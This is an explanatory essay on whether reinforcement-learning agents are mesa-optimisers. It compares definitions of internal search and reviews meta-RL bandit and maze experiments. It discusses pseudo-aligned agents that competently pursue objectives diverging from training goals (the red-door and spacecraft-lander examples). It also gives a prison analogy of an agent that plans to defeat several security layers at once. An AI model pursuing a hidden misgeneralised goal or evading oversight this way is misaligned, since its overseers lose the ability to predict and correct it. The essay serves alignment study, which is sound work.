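# Are reinforcement-learning agents already mesa-optimisers, and when would capable agents become them?

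## What a mesa-optimiser is and why the classification is disputed

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that runs an optimisation process of its own. It searches through possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores best by some internal standard. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the idea under this name in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worried that such a model might optimise for something other than what its makers trained it to do.

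Researchers disagree about whether any existing agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, since the relevant facts lie inside neural networks that are hard to interpret, but much of it is about how to define the term.

### Reinforcement learning in a maze

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. For example, an agent might learn to cross mazes on a grid. At each step it receives an observation, here a picture of the maze with its position marked, and makes one of four moves. It then gets a reward of 1 if the move brought it to the exit and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run through a maze, up to the exit or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

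The rule that turns observations into moves is the policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's basic concepts, notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and moves in an episode that ends at step $T$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Designers often also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, uses a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. This rule pushes a maze agent towards short routes without anyone telling it that short routes are good.

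Much of the later argument depends on the difference between the network's weights and its activations. Weights are numbers that the training algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts to make moves that led to high returns more likely. They stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the values the network computes from each new observation to choose a move. Recurrent networks carry activations over from one step to the next, which gives them a memory within the episode. A trained maze agent can therefore still change course halfway through a maze. If it searches through possible routes before moving, the search has to happen in the activations, using a procedure that training encoded in the weights.

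Researchers also divide agents into model-based and model-free. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the next chapter of the same tutorial, defines a model as a function that predicts how the environment will change and what reward will follow. An agent with a model can simulate several courses of action and then choose one. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, works this way, and its programmers wrote the search procedure themselves. Model-free methods skip the simulation and, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn good policies or values directly.

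"Model-free" describes only what the designers supplied. AlphaZero's designers built in search, so we already know that it searches. The open question is whether an agent given no model and no planning routine has developed something like them in training.

### Optimised or optimising

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through settings of the weights, moving towards those that do better on the training objective. It is called the base optimiser, and the training objective is called the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return.

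If the network that the base optimiser produces is itself an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the standard by which it chooses among its options is its mesa-objective. The prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the base optimiser and a meta-optimiser would sit one level above it. The term refers to the network as a whole, not to a smaller agent inside it, and it applies because of the algorithm the network runs.

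Two agents might solve mazes in different ways. One has learned rules such as "head towards the exit" and "turn back at a dead end". The other traces several routes from its position, compares their lengths and takes the shortest. They might make exactly the same moves on most mazes, but under the 2019 definition only the second is an optimiser.

The definition depends on a system's internals because a system can produce good results without being an optimiser. The standard illustration is a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* credits to Abram Demski. A cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The search was done by the person who considered possible designs and chose the cap. Filan was arguing against the view that a system optimises some quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system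 were absent or acting randomly. He admitted that the bottle cap was not a decisive counterexample, since a cap can be described more simply as a rigid object, so he added the example of his liver. He would earn nothing without a working liver, so his bank balance depends heavily on it, but it still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of his bank balance.

The same test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a controller searches for ways to keep a building's lights on, and a backup would take over without it, then removing the controller would not affect the lights, even though the controller was optimising.

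The relation between the two levels fits in two lines, if one assumes for simplicity that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy by its own standard:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

Training chooses the weights $\theta$ according to how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the second line, where the network uses it to arrive at its policy. Gradient descent never scores the mesa-objective itself, so it does not rule out any mesa-objective that leads to high-scoring behaviour in training.

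Hubinger and colleagues use a third term, the behavioural objective, for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by inferring a reward function from the system's observed behaviour. Arguably every system has one, even the bottle cap, but the bottle cap's objective is just to behave like a bottle cap, which is not useful to know. A system has a mesa-objective only if it performs internal search.

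Evan Hubinger gave a less trivial case in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). The OpenAI Five agents played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, and anyone watching would conclude that they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they had no very coherent internal objective and ran mostly on heuristics that training had selected because they won games, but he had no way of looking inside the agents to check. The case shows how easy it is to go from "we trained it to win" to "it looks as if it's trying to win" to "it is trying to win", though the last step needs its own evidence.

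### The red doors

Suppose designers train an agent on mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise produces the same scores in every training maze, so nothing in training favours one over the other.

Then someone puts the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may wander aimlessly because nothing it learned carries over. It may go to a blue door, and Hubinger and colleagues would call it robustly aligned if its objective also keeps matching the base objective elsewhere. Or it may cross the maze skilfully and stop at a red object. They call a mesa-optimiser that does this pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective matched the base objective on the training data but differs from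 it in new conditions.

A separate inner objective is a safety concern because an agent that has one can competently pursue an outcome nobody chose. Better search makes this problem worse, whereas the failures of an agent that is merely incompetent are easy to see and usually limited.

The designers can't tell from a perfect score in the red-door mazes which agent they have. They also can't tell from behaviour in training whether a model uses search or heuristics. As Hubinger stressed on AXRP, a model with an internal objective and a model with a set of learned rules may act identically in training and then generalise very differently.

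### What the 2019 paper left open

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, because they thought varied tasks and a bias towards compact solutions would favour them. They did not say that the agents of their day were mesa-optimisers, and they thought that producing one at the time would probably take a set-up built for the purpose. They were certain that existing systems produced no *dangerous* mesa-optimisers. In their view, the closest existing research was on agents that train across many tasks and then learn a new one without any change to their weights.

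They also wrote that it would be hard to tell whether any given model was a mesa-optimiser, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and there was no general and precise definition of "optimiser". Their own definition leaves a lot to judgement. It leaves open how many routes the maze agent must compare before the comparison counts as search, and whether it must finish one route before considering another. It is also unclear whether the agent explicitly represents an objective if its preference for short routes is spread over thousands of weights and no single value stands for "length". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a network and still classify it differently. Filan, looking back on his own post, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had produced a definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it optimises.

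Two years after the paper, Filan asked Hubinger on AXRP how often the networks people train are mesa-optimisers. Hubinger said "I have no idea", but guessed that most were not. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined the inner workings of a small network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. It concluded that mesa-optimisers which act as agents do exist and that this network is one. The researchers consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

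### Four questions in one

People who disagree about whether an agent "is a mesa-optimiser" may mean different things by the term. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, describes mesa-optimisation as learned models becoming internal optimisers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. The 2019 definition does not require divergence. Under that definition, an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors and searches for routes to them is a mesa-optimiser, even though its objective matches the training goal. Someone who requires divergence will say that this agent is not a mesa-optimiser, and will seem to be denying that it searches.

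*Does the agent optimise internally?* This is a question about the agent's algorithm, and the answer can be "sometimes". On AXRP, Filan asked whether he himself is a mesa-optimiser, given that he jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar and only occasionally sits down to plan. Hubinger thought he was, though not a central example. A full search before every muscle movement would take too much computation, but people do search at times and use the results to revise their habits. A maze agent could likewise plan at junctions and follow habits in the corridors.

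A mesa-optimiser must have an objective of its own, meaning one that the network itself uses to choose. This may be the same as the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. For example, an agent that searches over routes might well compare them by one standard near the exit and by another far from it.

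Whether a mesa-optimiser's objective is wrong depends on what one compares it with. A gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective is a failure of inner alignment, while a gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted is a failure of outer alignment. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to leave by the front door but rewarded it for reaching any door. An agent that searches for the nearest door is inner-aligned, but it will leave by the wrong door whenever another one is closer.

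Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A mesa-optimiser that collects red objects in a toy maze is harmless. The 2019 paper is particularly concerned with optimisers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world. A system can also be dangerous without doing any search. Filan gave the example of an enormous table that stores the action a dangerous optimiser would take in every situation. The table would do just as much harm as the optimiser, even though it never compares possible actions. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce such a table, which seems right, but he also granted that mesa-optimisers may not include every model worth worrying about.

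Whether a particular agent is a mesa-optimiser is best investigated in steps. The first is to choose a definition, because the same agent can meet one and fail another. This matters most for agents that learn during an episode. The second step is to examine the agent's behaviour in situations where a planner and a set of heuristics would act differently. If the behaviour suggests planning, the third step is to look inside the network for whatever seems to compare options, and test whether altering it changes the agent's moves as expected. Only then is it useful to ask what the comparison favours, since an agent that compares nothing has no mesa-objective. Whether and when more capable agents will become mesa-optimisers is a question about training processes in general, and forecasting it requires some idea of what present agents already do, including language models trained by reinforcement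 learning.

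## Choosing a definition before judging an agent

Researchers use at least four criteria to decide whether an agent optimises. Under the search criterion, the agent must internally generate options, evaluate them against an objective it represents, and select among them. The control criterion also includes agents that steer the world towards an outcome without comparing alternatives. Under the learning criterion, an agent counts if it improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed. Under the behavioural criterion, it counts if people can predict its actions well by assuming it pursues a goal, whatever happens inside it.

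Search and success don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases. A maze agent that plans its route from an outdated map is searching, but it walks into walls and never reaches the exit. An agent that follows the left-hand wall until it sees the exit gets out of many mazes without comparing routes.

### Search and control

The search criterion comes from the 2019 definition and is still commonly used, for example in the lecture text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Showing that an agent meets it requires evidence about the agent's algorithm.

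Soon after the 2019 paper came out, Abram Demski objected that it covered only one of two quite different kinds of process, which Demski's blog post *Selection vs Control* (2019) calls selection and control. An algorithm that tries a design, scores it and then tries another is a selection process. It can try any option, trying one does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A heat-seeking missile is a control process. It flies only one path, each turn limits its later options, and how good the path was becomes clear only when it is too late to fly another.

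The performance of a selection process is fairly easy to judge because the options and their scores are explicit, so anyone can compare the chosen option with a random one. Judging a control process requires imagining what else could have happened. It may also require guessing the target, since a controller doesn't have to represent it anywhere.

Demski went through a series of examples. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant works like a very complicated thermostat, and it achieves a great deal in difficult surroundings even though no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably calculates its course from formulas. A chess program searches through many moves, evaluating each one. Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition, but Demski thought that things become agent-like earlier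 in the series.

An experimenter can easily test for control by blocking a corridor, or moving the agent back three squares, and seeing whether it still reaches the exit. But nearly every competent agent will pass, so meeting the control criterion shows little more than that the training worked. A co-author of the 2019 paper pointed out in a comment on *Selection vs Control* that reinforcement learning puts every agent in a controller's position.

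Search and control are also hard to separate, because each can contain the other. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it picks each move by search. Within that search, choosing which line of play to examine next in limited time is itself a control problem. By the end of the post, Demski leaned towards treating selection and control as two ways of analysing a system, but admitted to still being somewhat confused.

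In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to mesa-optimisers and suggested that those that search were more worrying, because they could model the world, including their own training, and plan around it. A participant in the discussion doubted that the distinction would hold. Many problems that calculus solves exactly can be solved nearly as well by a well-tuned linear estimate, so a system that can't do calculus may still give good answers. Similarly, parts that only do control might together approximate search well.

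The crudest approximation of a search is a table of the answers it would give. For mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square is either open or wall, the table would need 2<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out to Demski that a circuit which simulates the search can be far smaller than the table, because its size depends mainly on how many steps the search takes. No network could store the table, so a network that chose well in all of those mazes would have to work out its answers from each layout. It might compare routes, or it might use a method that needs less computation and that nobody would call search. People would disagree about whether some methods in between count as search. The difference matters because an approximation could match the search in familiar mazes and fail in unfamiliar ones.

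### What counts as search

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) tried to find what accepted examples of search have in common. Most people would count Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses, and A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, but people disagree about natural selection and gradient descent. According to the post, the accepted examples all start with a large space of candidates and shrink it to one solution that meets some criterion. Picking one candidate out of 2<sup>N</sup> takes N bits of optimisation, so an investigator can ask where those bits come from.

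Suppose a maze has 1,024 possible routes, so identifying one takes ten bits of information. The agent notices that it has to cross a bridge in the north, which leaves 64 routes. This supplies four bits, and comparing the remaining routes will supply the other six. A researcher who expects search to look like a list of complete routes would miss the first step. Chess players similarly look for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. A network may therefore compare constraints or smaller problems, which may not look like solutions.

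NicholasKees and janus's description of search is still too loose to serve as a test. They raise the example of an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, as a problem for someone else's definition. They don't think this is what people mean by mesa-optimisation, but it seems to fit their own description almost as well.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, proposed a test based on what a process accepts and returns. General-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It doesn't have to list plans and score them. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store may check their calendar first, because free time is scarce, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. A route-finder going from Los Angeles to Seattle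 can first solve smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento, using the same procedure for each, as long as that procedure accepts new start and end points. Wentworth calls this property retargetability.

To show that a maze agent meets Wentworth's criterion, a researcher would find where the goal enters the computation, replace it with a different square, and check that the agent plans a route there. An agent that compares routes well but can only look for exits would fail this test, although it meets the 2019 definition. Wentworth's criterion allows more kinds of procedure than that definition does, but it requires the agent to handle a wider range of goals.

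Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, thought the definition was too broad. Inverting a matrix solves a standard line-fitting problem in one calculation, without considering any alternatives. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if they sometimes consider only one and accept it. This is closer to the meaning intended in the 2019 paper, but it doesn't specify how much weighing is enough.

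### Judging from the outside

A judge can apply the learning and behavioural criteria without looking inside the network. To test the learning criterion, an experimenter freezes the weights, gives the agent an unfamiliar task and measures whether it improves with practice. A maze agent passes if it wanders on its first run through a new maze and goes straight to the exit on its second.

Demski argued in 2020 that such agents deserve more concern than anything like a thermostat, because an agent that has learned how to learn can adapt to new situations and do things nobody has seen it do. But we can't tell how an agent improves just from seeing that it does. The maze agent, for example, may only have stored the position of the exit. Researchers have long had a similar dispute about agents that learn which of several options gives the most reward.

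The behavioural criterion draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The criterion is appealing because an agent does harm through its behaviour, whatever its algorithm. But people can make up a goal after the fact for almost anything, even a bottle cap. A supposed goal is informative only if it predicts what the agent does in situations that weren't used to guess the goal.

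Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a more measurable definition. Flint calls a system optimising if it moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it corrects the new guess and still arrives at 1.414. A tree is another example, and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a different orbit with no tendency to return.

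This definition also excludes the bottle and its cap, because nothing draws a water molecule back into the bottle once it is outside. But it is awkward for judging agents, because Flint applies it to a whole system, such as an agent together with its maze, and thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is optimising. A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on attempts to define the concept, accepts that very simple systems like this count and treats agents as the more interesting class.

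Flint answers that optimisation comes in degrees. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, so adding the robot lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* raised a different problem, which is that some programs find the lowest point of a curve directly, by solving an equation. These programs have no intermediate guess to disturb, yet they clearly optimise.

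### Five systems under the four criteria

The table applies the criteria to five systems whose training or construction is finished. The last column gives the verdict under the 2019 definition, which requires that the system searches and that training produced the search.

| System | Search | Control | Learning | Behavioural | Mesa-optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | Yes, but trivially | No |
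| Lookup table of good moves | No | Yes, in the situations it covers | Only if its entries depend on past events | Yes, in the situations it covers | No |
| Rules for perfect tic-tac-toe | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero with its hand-written tree search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Network that has learned its own tree search | Yes | Yes, if its world model is accurate | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes |

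All five pass the control and behavioural criteria, at least with qualifications. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, but so does "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees", and the second description involves no goal. The tic-tac-toe rules steer every game to a win or a draw, whatever the opponent does. Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of a task where training would not need to produce a mesa-optimiser, since simple rules already give perfect play.

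Whether the lookup table meets the learning criterion depends on how its makers index it. If each entry depends only on the current position, the table can't improve with practice. But if it has a separate entry for every possible history, it can respond to past failures exactly as a learner would, without running a learning algorithm.

AlphaZero searches, but its programmers wrote the search, so training did not produce an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the part of the network that estimates the value of each action. They call it an optimiser by design. A network without a built-in search that learned to do the same thing through training would be a mesa-optimiser, even if it ran the same computations as TreeQN.

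A definition can reasonably classify identical computations differently because of where they came from, since the origin affects what people know about them. AlphaZero's programmers know where it generates and scores moves, and they can limit the search or switch it off. If a search arose in training, nobody knows where those steps happen until someone works it out from the network.

A hand-written search can still have an unknown objective. AlphaZero's search relies on a trained network to judge positions that it has not played out to the end, so the network's errors affect which moves the search favours. Hubinger and colleagues also consider designs in which programmers write the optimisation procedure and training supplies only the objective. Such a system would not have learned to search, but its programmers would still have to find out what objective it had learned.

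The last row has at least one real candidate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that learned to play Sokoban with no built-in planning routine. The agent's procedure strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards along several paths in parallel.

### Agents that go wrong without searching

Matthew Barnett thought the search criterion was too narrow for safety purposes. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) argues that even humans, whose evolution was supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimisation, fail it because they rarely consider more than three or four alternatives before acting and rely mostly on heuristics. Barnett's second post on the subject, *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), describes an agent that goes wrong without any search.

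The agent's task is to land a spacecraft on a pad. Two flags mark the pad, but in training the pad is also always red, and the agent learns three rules about red ground. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps the two settings, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. When the agent is later used in a place where the pad is blue and a crater is red, it lands skilfully in the crater.

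This is the same mistake the maze agent made with the red doors, but this agent doesn't compare options. Barnett then imagined a far more capable agent with the same design, which has a long list of situations that each trigger a routine. One routine might prove theorems and another compute the fastest route to Paris. Some routines would involve search, but the mistake would lie in the rules for choosing which routine to run.

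Evan Hubinger replied that the more capable agent would be an optimiser whose objective switches with the situation. He thought researchers could identify the switching rules fairly easily, and that most of the difficult work would still happen in the optimisation. He worried more about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimisation, as people's seem to. Barnett was not persuaded, and gave the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing this person as maximising a single objective would be strained, and a tool for finding such objectives in networks might fail on an agent that works the same way.

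The lander shows that an agent can pursue a wrong goal without search, but not that such an agent can become capable enough to do serious harm. Barnett's more capable version gets at least some of its competence from routines that search. Hubinger thought that dangerous capability probably requires optimisation, but was "pretty uncertain".

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wanted to state the risk without mentioning search. In a comment on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Shah complained that readers of the 2019 paper tend to worry about agents with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah would rather they worried about any agent that it makes sense to describe as having a goal different from the training objective. On this view, the question is whether an agent's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not. The paper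 *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later set out this view with examples from trained systems, and dropped the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper.

Another commenter on Barnett's first post argued that even occasional search changes the risk. A hypothetical prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape, so her chance of getting past all five layers is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. The calculation doesn't apply to him, because he will try to make all five layers fail at once. Describing Bob as a bundle of habits would be accurate for about 96% of his day but would leave out the hour that matters to the prison. Shah replied that the argument for risk did not depend on the definition of a mesa-optimiser.

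Internal structure matters mainly because it may help predict what an agent will do in untested situations. The 2019 author who commented on *Selection vs Control* defined optimisers by search for this reason. When the input is very unfamiliar, a system that selects among options should still pick one that scores well by its own objective, whereas a controller may stop working. If the lander sees no red ground, none of its three rules applies, but an agent that searched for ways to reach something red might go looking for it.

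The same author had little confidence in this argument. A system might behave coherently across many situations without search, and the author would have preferred a distinction based purely on behaviour, but the 2019 authors had not managed to find one. Demski agreed that the argument was weak and pointed to a type of controller that it does not cover. Like the missile, such a controller could have a model of the world and an explicit target but calculate its course directly. It would use little computation, so a safety method that prevented search by limiting computation would not stop it.

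Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent can reasonably start with Shah's question, since the agent's behaviour matters most. But they can test the agent only in situations they think of. To predict its behaviour in other situations, they need some account of how it chooses actions, and whether it searches is a large part of that account.

### A definition that every capable agent meets

One way to avoid these disputes is to choose a broad definition. In a 2020 discussion of agents that learn during an episode, Adam Scholl joked about having become a "search panpsychist", after the view that everything has a mind. Scholl suspected that the usual idea of search was too narrow, and that many interesting systems can look like collections of simple controllers, such as thermostats, when viewed the wrong way. Scholl found it hard to see how an agent could find maze exits quickly and reliably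 without doing something that deserved to be called search.

Shah answered that this view settles the question by definition. Any generally intelligent system can learn quickly, so if learning quickly is enough to make something a mesa-optimiser, every generally intelligent policy produced by reinforcement learning is one. The probability that such a policy is a mesa-optimiser is then about 1, whatever experiments show. The only open question is whether reinforcement learning will produce general intelligence.

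People risk using a broad definition to make a forecast and a narrow one to draw conclusions from it. The claim that capable agents will be mesa-optimisers is close to a truism under the control criterion. But to conclude that those agents will contain an explicit objective for researchers to find and correct, we would need to show that they meet the search criterion.

A formal definition would make verdicts more consistent, but researchers would still have to choose one. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes detecting mesa-optimisers by measuring how close a system comes to an ideal agent. The ideal combines curiosity, which reduces prediction errors, with empowerment, roughly how much influence the agent's actions give it. A maze agent that compared routes but had no tendency to explore might score poorly on this measure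 and still be a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense.

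## Judging agents that learn during an episode

Some reinforcement-learning agents have met the learning criterion since 2016. That year, one group at Berkeley and OpenAI and another at DeepMind trained networks that improved at unfamiliar tasks while their weights stayed fixed. Both groups concluded that their networks had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm of their own. In 2020, alignment researchers argued over whether this was mesa-optimisation, and much of their disagreement was about how much can be inferred about an agent's algorithm from its behaviour.

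### How a network learns with its weights frozen

Suppose each maze has a hidden exit in a different place. No fixed route will work for every maze, so the agent has to find the exit and remember where it is. Designers train such an agent by picking a maze at random, letting the agent run through it twice, and then picking another. The agent keeps its memory between the two runs and loses it when the maze changes, so the two runs form one long episode. The network receives the agent's view of the maze, its previous move, and the reward that followed.

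Gradient descent adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over both runs. Exploring in the first run can raise the reward in the second, so training favours weights that make the network explore, store what it finds and use it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the balance between exploring and exploiting follows from rewarding the total, so nobody has to program it. If the trained agent's weights are frozen and it is still faster on its second run through a new maze, it must have stored what it learned in its activations.

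Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used this design in *RL²*, a name that refers to reinforcement learning at two speeds. A slow algorithm, written by programmers, adjusts the weights over many tasks, and the weights encode a fast algorithm that has to learn from only a few runs. Other researchers call the approach meta-reinforcement learning. Hochreiter and colleagues had already demonstrated learning with fixed weights in 2001, on prediction tasks where the network received the correct answer after each step.

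The mazes in *RL²* were small, and the agent saw them as images. It trained on 1,000 layouts and was tested on 1,000 new ones. Its successful first runs took 52.4 steps on average and its second runs 39.1, and in 91.7% of mazes the second path was no longer than the first. Further runs in the same maze brought no more improvement, though the agent had trained with only two runs per maze. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and started exploring again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights.

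Duan and colleagues also trained networks on multi-armed bandits. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has a limited number of pulls and must decide how many to use on finding a good arm. Two standard strategies serve as comparisons. Thompson sampling draws a payout probability for each arm from a distribution that is updated after each pull, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal when play goes on indefinitely and later rewards are discounted. The table shows average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

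| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell well short of the Gittins index only in the largest problem. Training seems to have been the obstacle, because the same kind of network matched the Gittins strategy when the researchers trained it to copy that strategy's moves. Similarly, on random decision problems with ten states and five actions, the network beat every comparison algorithm when it had 10 episodes to learn in, but fell slightly behind the best of them when it had 100.

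In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It did better than Thompson sampling and worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it played at chance level, so the network had been adapting to the rewards it received.

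The network's learned strategy also depended on which bandits it trained on. In one experiment, the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to one, so a pull on either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on these bandits learned to use that connection. They did better than networks trained on unrelated arms when the arms were linked, but worse when they were not.

One experiment used eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, although it paid only 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pull among the others. A player who does this can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the first ten arms one by one until one pays 5 brings in only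 11 on average.

The network could have learned to give up reward now for more reward later without planning. The informative arm was the same one in every episode, so the network could have done equally well with a fixed rule of pulling arm eleven and then whichever arm the payout indicated. Training gave the network plenty of opportunity to learn that rule, and the network would not need to consider any alternatives when following it.

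### Three ways to make the same choice

A smaller bandit with two arms, A and B, makes the problem precise. Before any pulls, every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each arm. The player has pulled A twice, winning once and losing once, and has never tried B. Two pulls remain.

With these starting beliefs, an arm that has won $w$ times and lost $l$ times has an expected payout of

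$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

This gives 2/4 for A and 1/2 for B, so a player who looked only at the next pull would be indifferent. But the first pull also provides information for the second. If the player pulls B and wins, B's expected payout rises to 2/3, and the player should pull it again. If B loses, its expected payout drops to 1/3, and the player should go back to A, which is still at 1/2. If the player starts with A instead, a win raises A only to 3/5, and after a loss the player should switch to B at 1/2. The expected totals are:

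$$\text{B first:}\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{13}{12}\approx 1.083$$

$$\text{A first:}\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{21}{20}=1.05$$

B is better because the player knows less about it, so one result changes the estimate more.

An agent could choose B in at least three ways. It could count the wins and losses on each arm and look up the best move for those counts in a table, which needs only 35 entries for a game of four pulls. It could follow a trained rule, such as "pull the arm with the better average, or the less-tried arm if the averages are equal". Or it could do the calculation above, working through each possible pull and result and comparing 1.083 with 1.05. Only the third method is clearly search, but all three agents pull B and pass the learning criterion, since their later choices depend on earlier results.

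A network's size can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. For 100 pulls, the table would need about 4.4 million entries, and the DeepMind network had only around 10,000 weights, so it can't have stored the table entry by entry. It could still be using the reflex, because the optimal choices follow a regular pattern, and a short rule that adds a bonus for unfamiliar arms reproduces most of that pattern.

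### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues tried to find out what kind of procedure their network had learned with the two-step task, a test from neuroscience. The agent first chooses between two actions. The first action leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and the second has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the state with the higher chance of reward changes from episode to episode.

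Model-free and model-based learners respond differently when the agent takes the second action, reaches X by an unlikely transition, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats the second action because a reward followed it. A learner with a model of the transitions should switch to the first action, which is more likely to lead to X. If the agent started the episode with no idea which state was better, the reward makes it 90% likely that X is. The first action then has a 66% chance of earning a reward, compared with 34% for the second.

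The network switched, which by the usual standards of neuroscience was model-based behaviour, even though the training algorithm was model-free. But Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based in this task. The odds of reaching each state never changed, so training could have taught the network two habits, taking the first action after a reward in X and the second after a reward in Y. An agent with these habits switches at the right moment without predicting where either action leads. Wang and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they suspected their network worked something like this.

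A later neuroscience paper, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, closed this loophole by occasionally reversing the transition probabilities. After a reversal, a fixed rule linking the rewarded state to an action fails, but a learner that keeps its model up to date can adjust. This test would be weaker for a network trained on such reversals, because training could give it a longer rule that also takes recent transitions into account.

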